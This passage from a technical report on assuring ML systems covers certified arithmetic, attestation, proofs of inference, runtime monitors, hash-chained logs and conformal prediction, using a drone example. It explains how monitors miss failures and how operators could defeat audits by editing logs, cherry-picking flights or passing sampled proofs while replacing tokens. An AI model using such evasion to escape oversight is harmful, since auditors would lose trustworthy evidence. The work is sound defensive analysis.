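One remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a small step, such as 1/1,024. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the total fits in memory, so the order of addition no longer affects the result. Geyer, Freitag and colleagues explore this approach at Airbus for custom aircraft chips in *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024). Multiplication still needs rounding, so their more accurate method adds the exact products and rounds only the total.

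Fixed-point units need less hardware than floating-point ones, but engineers must find out by experiment how many digits each network needs, and the fixed-point network still differs from the real-number one. Geyer and colleagues tried to bound the difference mathematically for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, but the bound grew from layer to layer until it was useless. A verifier could instead work directly on the whole-number network, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that this requires different methods from those of the mainstream tools.

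Another remedy is to keep floating point but fix the order of addition. Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation becomes practically sound if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed program. This assumes that the verifier's developers know all those details and no later software update changes them.

A fixed order can also be slow, because the program can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch size. *IsoMoE* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of one popular server program cuts the throughput of Llama-3 language models by up to 52% on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why operators largely limit deterministic execution to debugging and verification. The drone would probably lose less speed, since it handles one encounter at a time and its batch size never varies.

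Engineers could also use general software verifiers to check the program's source code, including its actual arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code whose correct verdicts were known, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the pieces and a wrong one on 3%.

For a network with few inputs, exhaustive checking avoids the problem. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding the inputs to a grid and running the network on the target device for every grid point, much as the Safety Net's designers check every point of their table. If the drone rounded speed to 100 values, heading to 360 and distance to 1,000, this would take 36 million runs. The method assumes the rounded inputs are precise enough for steering and the device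 always gives the same answer to the same input.

Murray instead leaves the arithmetic alone and allows for its errors in the certificate. Let *m* be the gap between the winning label's score and a competitor's. Let *L* be the most that this gap can change per unit of change in the input, and ε the largest change to the input that the certificate covers. In real arithmetic, the competitor cannot win if

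*m* > *L*ε

Murray's check uses *m̂*, the gap between the scores that the program actually computes, and requires

*m̂* > *L*ε + *E*₁ + *E*₂

Here *E*₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the original input, and *E*₂ bounds it on every altered input within ε. Suppose *m̂* is 2, *L* is 5 and ε is 0.3. Then *L*ε is 1.5, and the certificate holds if the two error bounds total less than 0.5. The bounds apply to any order of addition, although the machine-checked version of the theory covers only one order.

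The stricter check certifies fewer inputs. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measuring the actual errors recovers some of the loss:

| Test set | Certified in real arithmetic | Certified for 32-bit execution | The same, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
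| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The new check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. On the networks with magnified rounding errors, it certified nothing at the usual perturbation sizes, which is the safe answer. It also certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which many AI chips use. The theory does not cover chips or combined operations that depart from standard rounding. The implementation handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and nobody has formally verified its code.

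### Hashes, builds and signed statements

Even a proof about the exact program is useful only if the operator runs that program. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting about AI assurance, similarly notes that evaluation results may no longer be valid once a model is modified. The methods below can show which system ran, but not how good it is. If the certified network steers the drone towards another aircraft, they can show only that the certified network was in control.

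The method that needs the least computation is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates in one pass through a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A certifier can record the hash of the weights it examined, and an inspector can later compare it with the hash of the file on the drone.

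A matching hash shows that the stored file is the certified one, but not that the drone loaded it. If the drone's own software reports the hash, the inspector has to trust that software. Compressing the network changes its hash, so the certifier needs to examine and hash the final version.

The code that runs the network needs the same check. A build is reproducible if the same source code and tools always produce an identical program file. An outsider can then rebuild the program and compare hashes to check that it came from the source code reviewers read. The maker has to fix the version of every tool and remove variations such as timestamps. The outsider still has to trust the compiler. Identical programs may add numbers in different orders when they run, so matching hashes do not guarantee identical arithmetic.

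In hardware attestation, the processor, rather than the software, reports what has been loaded. It hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the certified ones. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, this can show that the expected model has loaded, that nobody has tampered with the code and that both run in an encrypted environment.

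The auditor must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and how they manage their keys. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that the auditor must trust the chip's built-in software and the chip's resistance to leaks through side channels such as timing or power use. Protection against someone with physical access is limited, so operators may also need sealed enclosures. The method requires particular processors, and current versions are unsuitable for running the largest models at scale.

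The AI developer Anthropic describes a design in which a separate server checks the attestation before releasing decryption keys. That server determines which environments count as trusted, and Anthropic is exploring versions in which other parties run it. A signed statement from the provider alone, without special hardware, is much weaker evidence because, as Song notes, it comes from the party whose cheating the check is meant to detect.

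An auditor who holds the weights can also rerun a recorded request and compare the outputs. *DiFR* (2025) explains that they should match exactly if execution is deterministic and uses the same kind of device. Real services often mix several types of GPU and custom software, which rules out this simple comparison.

### Proofs that a given model produced an output

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced an output without revealing the weights. It involves three steps:

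1. The provider publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without disclosing them.
2. For each request, the provider returns the output with a proof that the committed weights produced it from that input.
3. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

The checker has to trust the cryptography and the checking program, but not the provider or a chip maker. Producing the proof takes a great deal of computation. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an earlier system that needed 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The proof costs about 6.4 cents and still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. It is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

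Sable does this without zero knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so the current version suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. Song puts its proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-GPU server needs to read in the text.

Both systems' proofs need exact whole numbers, so each system replaces the original model with a whole-number version. On a standard text, Sable's version and the original agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. A provider that keeps serving the original therefore has a proof about a different model. For the proof to apply, the provider would have to serve the whole-number version, and certifiers would have to evaluate that version.

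Checking only samples of the computation is faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the evidence is only statistical, and each proof reveals the weights it samples.

Song's FlashProve-Next is designed to keep the weights hidden while checking samples of the original floating-point computation, within a tolerance for rounding. Its commitment also covers the number formats, the rule for choosing tokens and any hidden instructions to the model, which can change how the same weights behave. One proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time.

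At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens makes proving take about 6.6 times as much computation.

Proofs are more manageable for small networks such as the drone's. *NanoZK* (2026) reports 4.8 to 6.3 seconds to prove one block of a network with 64 to 768 units per layer, and about 0.02 seconds to check the 2-kilobyte proof. That is too slow to prove every steering decision in flight, but after an incident the operator could prove that the certified network made a particular turn, if the drone had recorded the exact inputs.

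## Runtime monitors and the logs they leave

Even if an auditor knows which network steered the drone, the proof may not have applied on a given flight. The proof shows that the drone is safe if certain assumptions hold, including that the distance estimate is within 10 metres of the truth. Engineers can turn a proof of this form into a runtime monitor that checks the assumptions during operation and logs the results for an auditor to examine later.

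### From a proof to a monitor

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method for deriving monitors from proofs about physical systems under computer control. Their main example is a water tank. A controller measures the water level *x*, sets the flow *f* and runs again after at most ε seconds. The tank overflows above level *m*. In the model, the controller may choose any flow that satisfies

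−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε

A negative flow drains the tank. The upper limit is the flow that would exactly fill the remaining space in ε seconds. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the level starts between 0 and *m*, it stays there in every run of the model.

The real tank may behave differently because a valve leaks, a sensor fails or the installed controller follows another filling strategy. The monitor therefore compares each pair of successive measurements with the model. Write *x* for the earlier level, *x*⁺ for the new one, *f*⁺ for the chosen flow and *t*⁺ for the time between the measurements. The monitor requires all of the following:

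- −1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε, so the model allows the flow
- *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺, so the level changed as the flow predicts
- *x* ≥ 0 and *x*⁺ ≥ 0, so neither level is impossible
- 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε, so the controller ran on time

For example, suppose a 10-litre tank holds 9 litres and its controller runs every 2 seconds, so the highest permitted flow is 0.5 litres per second. At 0.4 litres per second, the tank should hold 9.8 litres after 2 seconds. A reading of 9.9 violates the second condition, although the tank has not overflowed. Water is entering in a way the model leaves out, so the proof no longer covers what happens next. A monitor that checked only whether the level was below *m* would not fire until the overflow had begun.

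Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts at a safe level and every pair of measurements passes, the latest measured level is safe. Each passing pair is a step the model could have taken, so the whole sequence is a possible run of the model, and the original proof covers every run.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X derives the conditions. It starts from the statement that the model has a run leading from the old measurements to the new ones. This is not true for all possible measurements, so the prover cannot finish the proof. It simplifies the statement until only arithmetic remains, and this unproved arithmetic becomes the monitor. During operation, the monitor fills in the actual measurements, which completes the proof for the current run. The prover also shows that the arithmetic implies the original statement. This guards against mistakes that are easy to make when writing the conditions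 by hand, such as forgetting that the level must be non-negative at both measurements.

The check on the new level can detect a problem only after it has begun. ModelPlex therefore also produces a controller monitor, which tests each command before it reaches the valve. In the 10-litre tank, it would reject a flow of 0.8 litres per second, because that could raise the level to 10.6 litres, and substitute a command that the proof covers. A prediction monitor also tests whether the command would remain safe if the water's behaviour differed from the model by up to a stated amount. Without a limit on that difference, no monitor can guarantee safety between measurements, because nobody observes the tank then.

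Real sensors are never exact, so a monitor based on the ideal model would fire very often. Mitsch and Platzer allow for a sensor error of up to *u*, an actual flow of up to *d* times the chosen one, and a clock that runs slow by up to a fraction *c*. With *x*ₛ as the measured level, the upper limit on the flow becomes

*f* ≤ (*m* − *x*ₛ − *u*)(1 − *c*)/(*d*ε)

If *u* is 0.1 litres, *d* is 1.1 and *c* is 0.01, the highest permitted flow in the example falls from 0.5 to about 0.4 litres per second. The tank fills more slowly, but the monitor gives fewer false alarms.

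The monitor's own arithmetic also involves rounding. ModelPlex computes a range that contains each exact value, so rounding can cause an unnecessary alarm but cannot hide a violation. Rose Bohrer and colleagues extended this approach with VeriPhy, which turns a verified model into a verified executable program. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes how they proved the interval arithmetic correct in a second theorem prover.

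A controller monitor tests commands without examining how the controller computed them, so the controller can be a neural network. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes work that uses ModelPlex to restrict reinforcement learning to actions that a verified model allows. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

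A program can check directly whether the drone's speed is within the ODD. The 10-metre condition is harder to check because the drone does not know the true distance, but limits on its motion allow a partial check. If the distance can change by at most 60 metres in a second, then two estimates made a second apart, each within 10 metres of the truth, can differ by at most 80 metres. If the estimate jumps from 500 to 400 metres in that second, at least one of the two estimates broke the condition. A constant error of 30 metres passes this check because the estimates still change by the right amount.

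### Rules about time

Turning away takes several seconds, so a monitor cannot judge it from a single reading. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for rules about how measurements change over time. The operator □ with the subscript [*a*, *b*] means "at every moment from *a* to *b* seconds from now", and ◇ means "at some moment" in that period. One rule for the drone, with *e* as the distance estimate in metres, is:

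□[0, 60] ◇[0, 3] (*e* ≥ 310)

Whenever the estimated distance drops below 310 metres during the next minute, it must return to at least 310 metres within 3 seconds. The threshold is 310 because the estimate may be up to 10 metres too high, so only an estimate of at least 310 metres guarantees a true distance of at least 300.

STL also provides a numerical margin, which is positive when the readings satisfy the rule and negative when they violate it. For the condition *e* ≥ 310, the margin is *e* − 310. For ◇ it is the largest margin in the period, and for □ it is the smallest.

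During flight, the later readings are not yet available, so Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, compute the lowest and highest margins that any continuation could produce. If both are positive, the rule holds whatever happens next. If both are negative, the drone has already broken it. Otherwise, the verdict is "not yet known".

The table below shows the 3-second part of the rule evaluated on invented readings, one per second, starting when the estimate drops below 310 metres. The camera software reports distances from 0 to 1,000 metres, so no margin can exceed 690.

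| Seconds since the drop | Estimate *e* | *e* − 310 | Possible final margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 304 | −6 | −6 to 690 | Not yet known |
| 1 | 292 | −18 | −6 to 690 | Not yet known |
| 2 | 298 | −12 | −6 to 690 | Not yet known |
| 3 | 322 | 12 | 12 | Satisfied |

The final margin cannot be lower than −6, because ◇ takes the largest value and the first reading already gives −6. The reading at 3 seconds is the last in the period and sets the final margin at 12. A final reading of 308 would have given a margin of −2 and the verdict "violated". A reading of 315 at 2 seconds would have satisfied the rule a second earlier.

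The full rule applies the same test starting at each moment of the minute. The monitor can report a violation as soon as one occurs, but it can confirm compliance only after the minute is over. If a rule must always hold, with no time limit, a finite log can never confirm compliance.

Monitoring takes little computing time. In *MSTLO*, Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) timed a monitoring tool on a laptop, using a formula with one operator inside another and periods of up to 1,000 seconds. Plain true-or-false verdicts took about 0.3 microseconds per reading. Computing the range of possible margins took 469 microseconds, still fast enough for a drone that takes one reading per second.

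However, the margin is based on the estimated distances, not the true ones. If the camera software overestimates every distance by 30 metres, the final reading of 322 metres means the true distance is 292 metres. The verdict is "satisfied" with 12 metres to spare, even though the other aircraft is still too close.

### Switching to a simpler controller

In runtime assurance, a simple verified controller takes over when the monitor fires. *GURU* (2026) traces this arrangement, known as Simplex, to work by Sha in 2001 and lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft. The main controller can be complex and unverified, as long as the switch happens while the simple controller can still prevent harm.

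The drone's fallback could be a fixed manoeuvre that turns directly away from the other aircraft and descends. Let *s* be the smallest acceptable separation, *v* the highest closing speed and *b* the largest error in the estimate. The monitor checks every τ seconds, and the fallback needs *r* seconds to stop the aircraft getting closer. The drone should switch as soon as

*e* ≤ *s* + *v*(τ + *r*) + *b*

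The product *v*(τ + *r*) is the distance that the aircraft may close before the next check and during the manoeuvre. If *s* is 100 metres, *v* is 40 metres per second, τ is 0.5 seconds, *r* is 4 seconds and *b* is 10 metres, the switch happens at 290 metres. The neural network should start turning at 310 metres, half a second before the switch. At a closing speed of 60 metres per second, the switching distance rises to 380 metres, and the fallback would take over before the network was due to turn. The engineers would then need a faster manoeuvre or have to accept that the fallback handles the fastest encounters.

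The fallback gives no protection against a fault it shares with the main controller. If both depend on the camera, neither will avoid an aircraft that the camera misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate components remain vulnerable to such shared faults, which are common in learned components. It adds that using different algorithms or sensors reduces the risk. The drone's fallback could use a radio receiver, but this would not detect aircraft that broadcast nothing.

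### False alarms and missed failures

A monitor can err by firing when the system is safe or by staying silent when it is unsafe. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability that a monitor fires at least once during a safe run. This risk grows with the number of checks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, a monitor has a 63% chance of firing at least once in 1,000 independent checks.

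Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors for a network that finds runways in camera images. Under a fairly strict test of position, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the ODD. The second rejected images whose brightness, colour saturation or level of detail was unusual compared with the training images. The third compared the network's internal values with those it had produced for correct detections in training. The table gives the results as percentages of all images.

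| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image appearance | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors missed 52% of the network's errors and rejected 39% of its correct results. The network failed on 81.6% of images deliberately degraded with the heaviest random noise. The appearance monitor caught all of these failures, but only because it rejected every image. The internal-values monitor caught hardly any. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

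How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each kind of error costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated this for simulated robot arms. When an alarm sounded, the robot stopped, reset and tried again. Let *p* be the share of attempts that would fail without a monitor, *S* the average saving per failing attempt and *F* the average cost of a false alarm. The monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

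*f*\* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *S*/*F*

In one set of tests, 13.7% of attempts failed. A monitor that fired when the arm had stopped making progress caught 87.9% of the failures but also interrupted 7.25% of the successful attempts. Under the study's assumption that one reset costs as much as ten typical successful attempts, *S* was about 0.079 resets and *F* about 1.24, which gives a break-even false-alarm rate of 1.01%. The monitor's rate was about seven times that, so using it cost more than having no monitor. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3%.

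Many alarms also came too late. On average, the monitor fired at step 133 of the 220 allowed per attempt. The researchers restarted failed attempts from saved points to see when the robot could still have succeeded. Even with a scripted recovery manoeuvre available, 32 of the 66 failures had no saved point that met the study's test for a likely recovery. For the other 34, the last such point was at a median of step 64.

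These figures do not transfer directly to the drone. All the robot's failures were timeouts, which lost only time, and the researchers chose the penalties themselves. A collision is much worse than an unnecessary turn. If 1 in 10,000 encounters led to a collision without a monitor, and preventing one was worth 1,000 unnecessary turns, the same formula would give a break-even rate of about 10% for a monitor that caught every case. The same monitor can therefore be worthwhile in one use and not in another.

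### What a monitor cannot observe

The most useful monitor would compare each output with the correct answer. Dario and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, but they call this definition purely theoretical because applying it requires the correct answer for every input. The drone, for example, relies on the camera's estimate of distance because it does not have the true distance in flight.

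Runtime monitors check indirect signs of error, such as the brightness of an image, the agreement between two sensors or the plausibility of a movement. Statistical tests for drift, which compare recent inputs with older ones, are also indirect. A network may handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one, so no such sign matches the model's errors exactly.

Sometimes the truth becomes available later, for example from other aircraft's radio broadcasts, but sometimes it never does. If neither the drone's camera nor its radio detected a glider, nothing on board can show that the drone passed close to it.

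Missing data is especially dangerous when a monitor treats it as evidence of compliance. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes a scenario in which four surveillance platforms together broke three mission rules. Each platform's own monitor reported no violation because the platform stayed within its individual limits. A central monitor that combined the platforms' messages detected all three violations when communication worked, but it gave three false all-clears in the tests when messages were lost or jammed. For example, a lost image made a forbidden set of information look incomplete, and a jammed platform made the group's total radio emissions look acceptable.

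The remedy is to treat "unknown" as a separate verdict. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a learned component report it explicitly whenever observations are unavailable, uncertainty exceeds its limit or an assumption fails. The drone's designers must then decide how the drone should respond. Switching to the fallback after every lost reading would be cautious but would cause more unnecessary manoeuvres.

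### What a log entry must contain

A log entry of "no violation" is weak evidence if nobody can tell which model and monitor produced it. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for AI systems that look for bugs in new code. A provider can replace a model without changing its name, so old results may come from a model that is no longer in use.

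Their program accepts a record as evidence only if its scope, configuration, origin, age and integrity fit the claim. If required evidence is missing, the result is "inconclusive". When the researchers switched from one OpenAI model to another, the program stopped accepting the old model's records. The tests used 80 stored runs and measured how quickly the program updated its verdicts, not whether the verdicts were right.

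A drone's log entry needs several fields to support later checks:

| Field | Later check that it supports |
|---|---|
| Model version, with hashes of the weights, program and settings | Comparing the system in use with the certified one |
| Input, or its hash | Rerunning the model, or confirming a copy of the input kept elsewhere |
| Output | Comparing the output with a rerun, or with the truth if it becomes available |
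| Uncertainty | Testing whether the stated error limits held as often as promised |
| Monitor verdict, with the monitor's version and thresholds | Counting false alarms and missed failures |
| Human action | Separating the system's performance from the operator's corrections |
| Time and sequence number | Matching the entry with other records and finding gaps |

A log that omits human actions can make the system look better than it is. If a remote pilot took over shortly before the drone would have turned the wrong way, the log would show a safe outcome that the steering network did not produce. Small clock errors can also make a comparison useless. At a closing speed of 40 metres per second, a clock that is 2 seconds off shifts the expected distance by 80 metres, eight times the error that the proof allows.

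Logging a hash of each input takes much less space than logging the input itself, but nobody can rerun the model from a hash. A plain hash also may not keep the input secret. If a drone rounds its steering inputs to 36 million possible combinations, a computer can quickly hash them all and find the one that matches. Adding a long random number to each input before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

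### Linking the entries with hashes

An operator who wants to hide a mistake could edit the log after an incident. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each entry receives a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here *H* is a cryptographic hash function, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. If someone changes entry 400 in a log of 1,000 entries, *h*₄₀₀ no longer matches. Correcting *h*₄₀₀ changes *h*₄₀₁, and so on up to *h*₁₀₀₀.

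With the chain alone, the operator can still edit an entry, recompute all 601 values and present a consistent new log. To prevent this, the operator must publish the latest value, typically 32 bytes long, somewhere outside its control, for example by sending it to the aviation authority every evening. If somebody later edits an entry from before that evening, the recomputed chain no longer ends in the published value.

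Edits made before publication cannot be detected, so an operator who publishes every minute has much less opportunity to cheat than one who publishes every month. An operator could also keep two chains and show a different one to each auditor. A public register prevents this because everyone sees the same value.

With a simple chain, an auditor checking an entry must recompute every hash between it and the published value. With a tree of hashes, about 20 hashes are enough to show that an entry belongs to a published log of a million entries, and the operator does not have to disclose the other entries.

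### An intact log can be incomplete

A chain that matches its published values shows that the recorded entries have not changed since publication, but not that they were true when the drone wrote them or that the drone recorded everything.

Some events never reach the log, for example because the power may fail before the drone writes an entry. Sequence numbers reveal entries that disappeared after being numbered, but not events that never received a number. Regular "still running" entries help expose periods when the recorder was off. An auditor can also compare the log with records that the operator does not control, such as radar tracks.

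Sampling leaves other gaps. To save space, an operator might record a random 1% of encounters. If 5 violations occurred among 10,000 encounters, there is a 95% chance that the sample contains none of them. In that case, an auditor would find no violations even though the log was accurate and unaltered.

If operators store only the cases in which a monitor fired, because these seem the most informative, the log omits every failure that the monitor missed. In the runway experiment, the three monitors together accepted 59.2% of the images, and the network was wrong on 17.7% of those. A log of rejected images would contain none of these errors. To find them, somebody has to draw a random sample of accepted images and determine the right answers by other means.

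The party under audit may also choose which logs to submit. An operator with 20 drones could submit the logs of the 5 that performed best, and every chain would pass. The operator can prevent this by registering each drone and the start of each flight in advance, so that missing logs are noticeable. The auditor should then select the flights to examine. Any failure rate calculated from selected or incomplete logs does not account for what they omit.

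### Privacy and storage

Complete records may be too large to keep. A camera that takes ten 2-megabyte images per second produces 72 gigabytes an hour. Replacing each image with a 200-byte entry that includes its hash reduces this to about 7 megabytes an hour. One compromise is to keep short entries for every image, but full images only from the seconds around each alarm and from a random sample of the remaining flight time. The random sample is necessary because the images around alarms cannot show what the monitor missed.

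Full records also create a privacy problem. Images from a power-line inspection may show people in their gardens, and a chatbot's log may contain medical or financial details. People may ask an operator to delete such data while an auditor wants it kept, and the law may set both minimum and maximum storage periods.

Deleting an entry from a hash chain normally makes the later hashes impossible to check. The operator can avoid this by storing the personal data separately and putting only a hash of it, computed with a secret random number, into the chain. After the operator deletes the data and the random number, the chain still passes every check, and the remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the person. But nobody can then rerun the model on the deleted input or determine whether the model's output was right.

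Restricting access can reduce the need for early deletion. The operator could encrypt the images and give the key to an independent custodian, who releases it only for an investigation. An auditor could also examine the images on the operator's premises and take away only the results. Both arrangements protect bystanders better than handing over copies. However, other experts can repeat the auditor's analysis only if they also get access while the images still exist.

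## Uncertainty measures and what they guarantee

An operator who logs the drone's distance estimates and later learns the true distances can make two kinds of statement about error. The first describes the uncertainty in a single output, such as "this aircraft is 420 metres away, give or take 6". The second describes the uncertainty in a performance figure, such as "the distance estimate is more than 10 metres out in an estimated 1% of encounters, and the true rate is probably no more than 1.2%". Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, make a similar distinction for an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. They measure performance by the probability that the aircraft stays close enough to the centre line, and treat the uncertainty in that probability separately.

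### Bounds on a failure rate

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability in every trial, and testers see *k* failures in *n* independent trials. The exact binomial bound at 95% confidence is the failure probability *u* at which *k* or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *u*ⁱ (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over *i* from 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* trials fail. If testers always calculate their bound this way, it will be too low in at most 5% of test campaigns. For the drone, 100 large errors in 10,000 encounters give a bound of about 1.2%.

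With no failures, the sum has only one term, so (1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which makes *u* roughly 3/*n*. Therefore, 300 clean trials support a failure rate of at most 1%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. The 400 encounters without a violation in the earlier example give a bound of 0.75%, so they could not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 200 (0.5%).

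*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) applies the bound to a car's stop-sign detector. The chance of missing a sign without a warning must be at most 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. To reach that confidence in a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, the detector must miss fewer than 149, which is stricter than 0.2% of the images (200).

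That limit assumes perfect data and a car that never leaves the tested conditions. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, and every wrong label might hide a miss, the limit falls to fewer than 64. The car may also cross a border or meet a new design of sign. Nobody can test for every such case, so Kläs and colleagues assume the detector always fails outside its intended conditions. If those cases make up 0.05% of its use, they take up a quarter of the 0.2% before testing starts.

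A runtime monitor can recover some of this loss. In the example, it catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but the calculation uses only the lower confidence bound, 30%. If the labels are correct, the permitted bound from testing then rises from 0.15% to 0.21%.

The formula also assumes independent trials. If a car films 100,000 frames at 500 junctions, the effective number of trials may be closer to 500 than to 100,000, because a detector that misses a sign in one frame is likely to miss it in the next.

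### Why learning-theory bounds are loose

The binomial bound needs test cases that played no part in training. The earlier learning-theory bound on the gap between measured and future error can also use training data, but training chooses the weights to suit those data. It therefore has to hold for every network that training could have produced. For *N* possible networks and *n* training cases, a standard version limits the gap, with probability 1 − δ, to

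ε = √((ln *N* + ln(2/δ)) / (2*n*))

A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln *N* is about 22 million. With a million training images and δ = 0.05, ε is about 3.3. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information about the network's error rate. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 110 billion images.

If engineers fix the network first and then test it on 10,000 new images, *N* is 1 and ε is about 0.014. More refined learning-theory bounds account for which networks training tends to find. They can be much tighter, but for large networks they usually remain far above the measured test error.

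### Calibration

Many models attach a confidence to each output. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

Pr(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*, for every value of *c*

Of all the answers to which a calibrated model attaches 80%, for example, 80% are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. Testers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose that the drone's software also classifies flying objects as aircraft or birds, and testers check 1,000 of its answers:

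| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 400 | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Above 80% | 600 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 5 percentage points. If the testers had put all the answers into one group, the average confidence would have been 85% and the accuracy 84%, for an ECE of 1 point. An ECE therefore means little unless the testers also report how they grouped the answers.

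A low ECE also does not make the confidence informative. This classifier could assign 84% confidence to every answer and have an ECE of zero, but the operator would learn nothing about which answers to check.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into intervals or sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the common "split" version, which keeps the training data and calibration data apart. For the drone's distance estimate and a target of 90%, the steps are:

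1. Train the camera software, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on 99 new encounters with known distances, and record the size of each error as a score.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest, *q*.
4. In each later encounter, report the estimate plus or minus *q*.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Independent cases from one unchanging source satisfy this condition. If there are no ties, the next encounter's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the 99 calibration scores. It is at most *q* exactly when it is among the lowest 90, so the interval contains the true distance with 90% probability.

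For *n* calibration scores and a permitted miss rate α, the method takes the score at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. Coverage, the probability that the interval contains the truth, then satisfies

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

With 99 scores, these limits are 90% and 91%. Coverage in the example is exactly 90% because 0.9 × 100 is a whole number. Tied scores can push coverage above the upper limit, but the lower limit still holds.

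The proof assumes nothing about the network. If the network is poor, *q* may be 300 metres, and the interval is still valid but too wide to be useful. Engineers can also choose another score, such as the error divided by the estimated distance, which produces wider intervals for aircraft that are further away. For a classifier, the method returns a set of labels, such as "aircraft or bird".

Higher coverage targets require more calibration data. According to *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a finite interval with coverage 1 − α requires at least (1 − α)/α calibration cases. That is 9 cases for 90% coverage, 99 for 99% and 9,999 for 99.99%.

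### What the average hides

Like the earlier 99% figure, the 90% is an average over all encounters. If the interval contains the true distance in 95% of daytime encounters and 45% of those at dusk, and a tenth of encounters occur at dusk, overall coverage is still 90%:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

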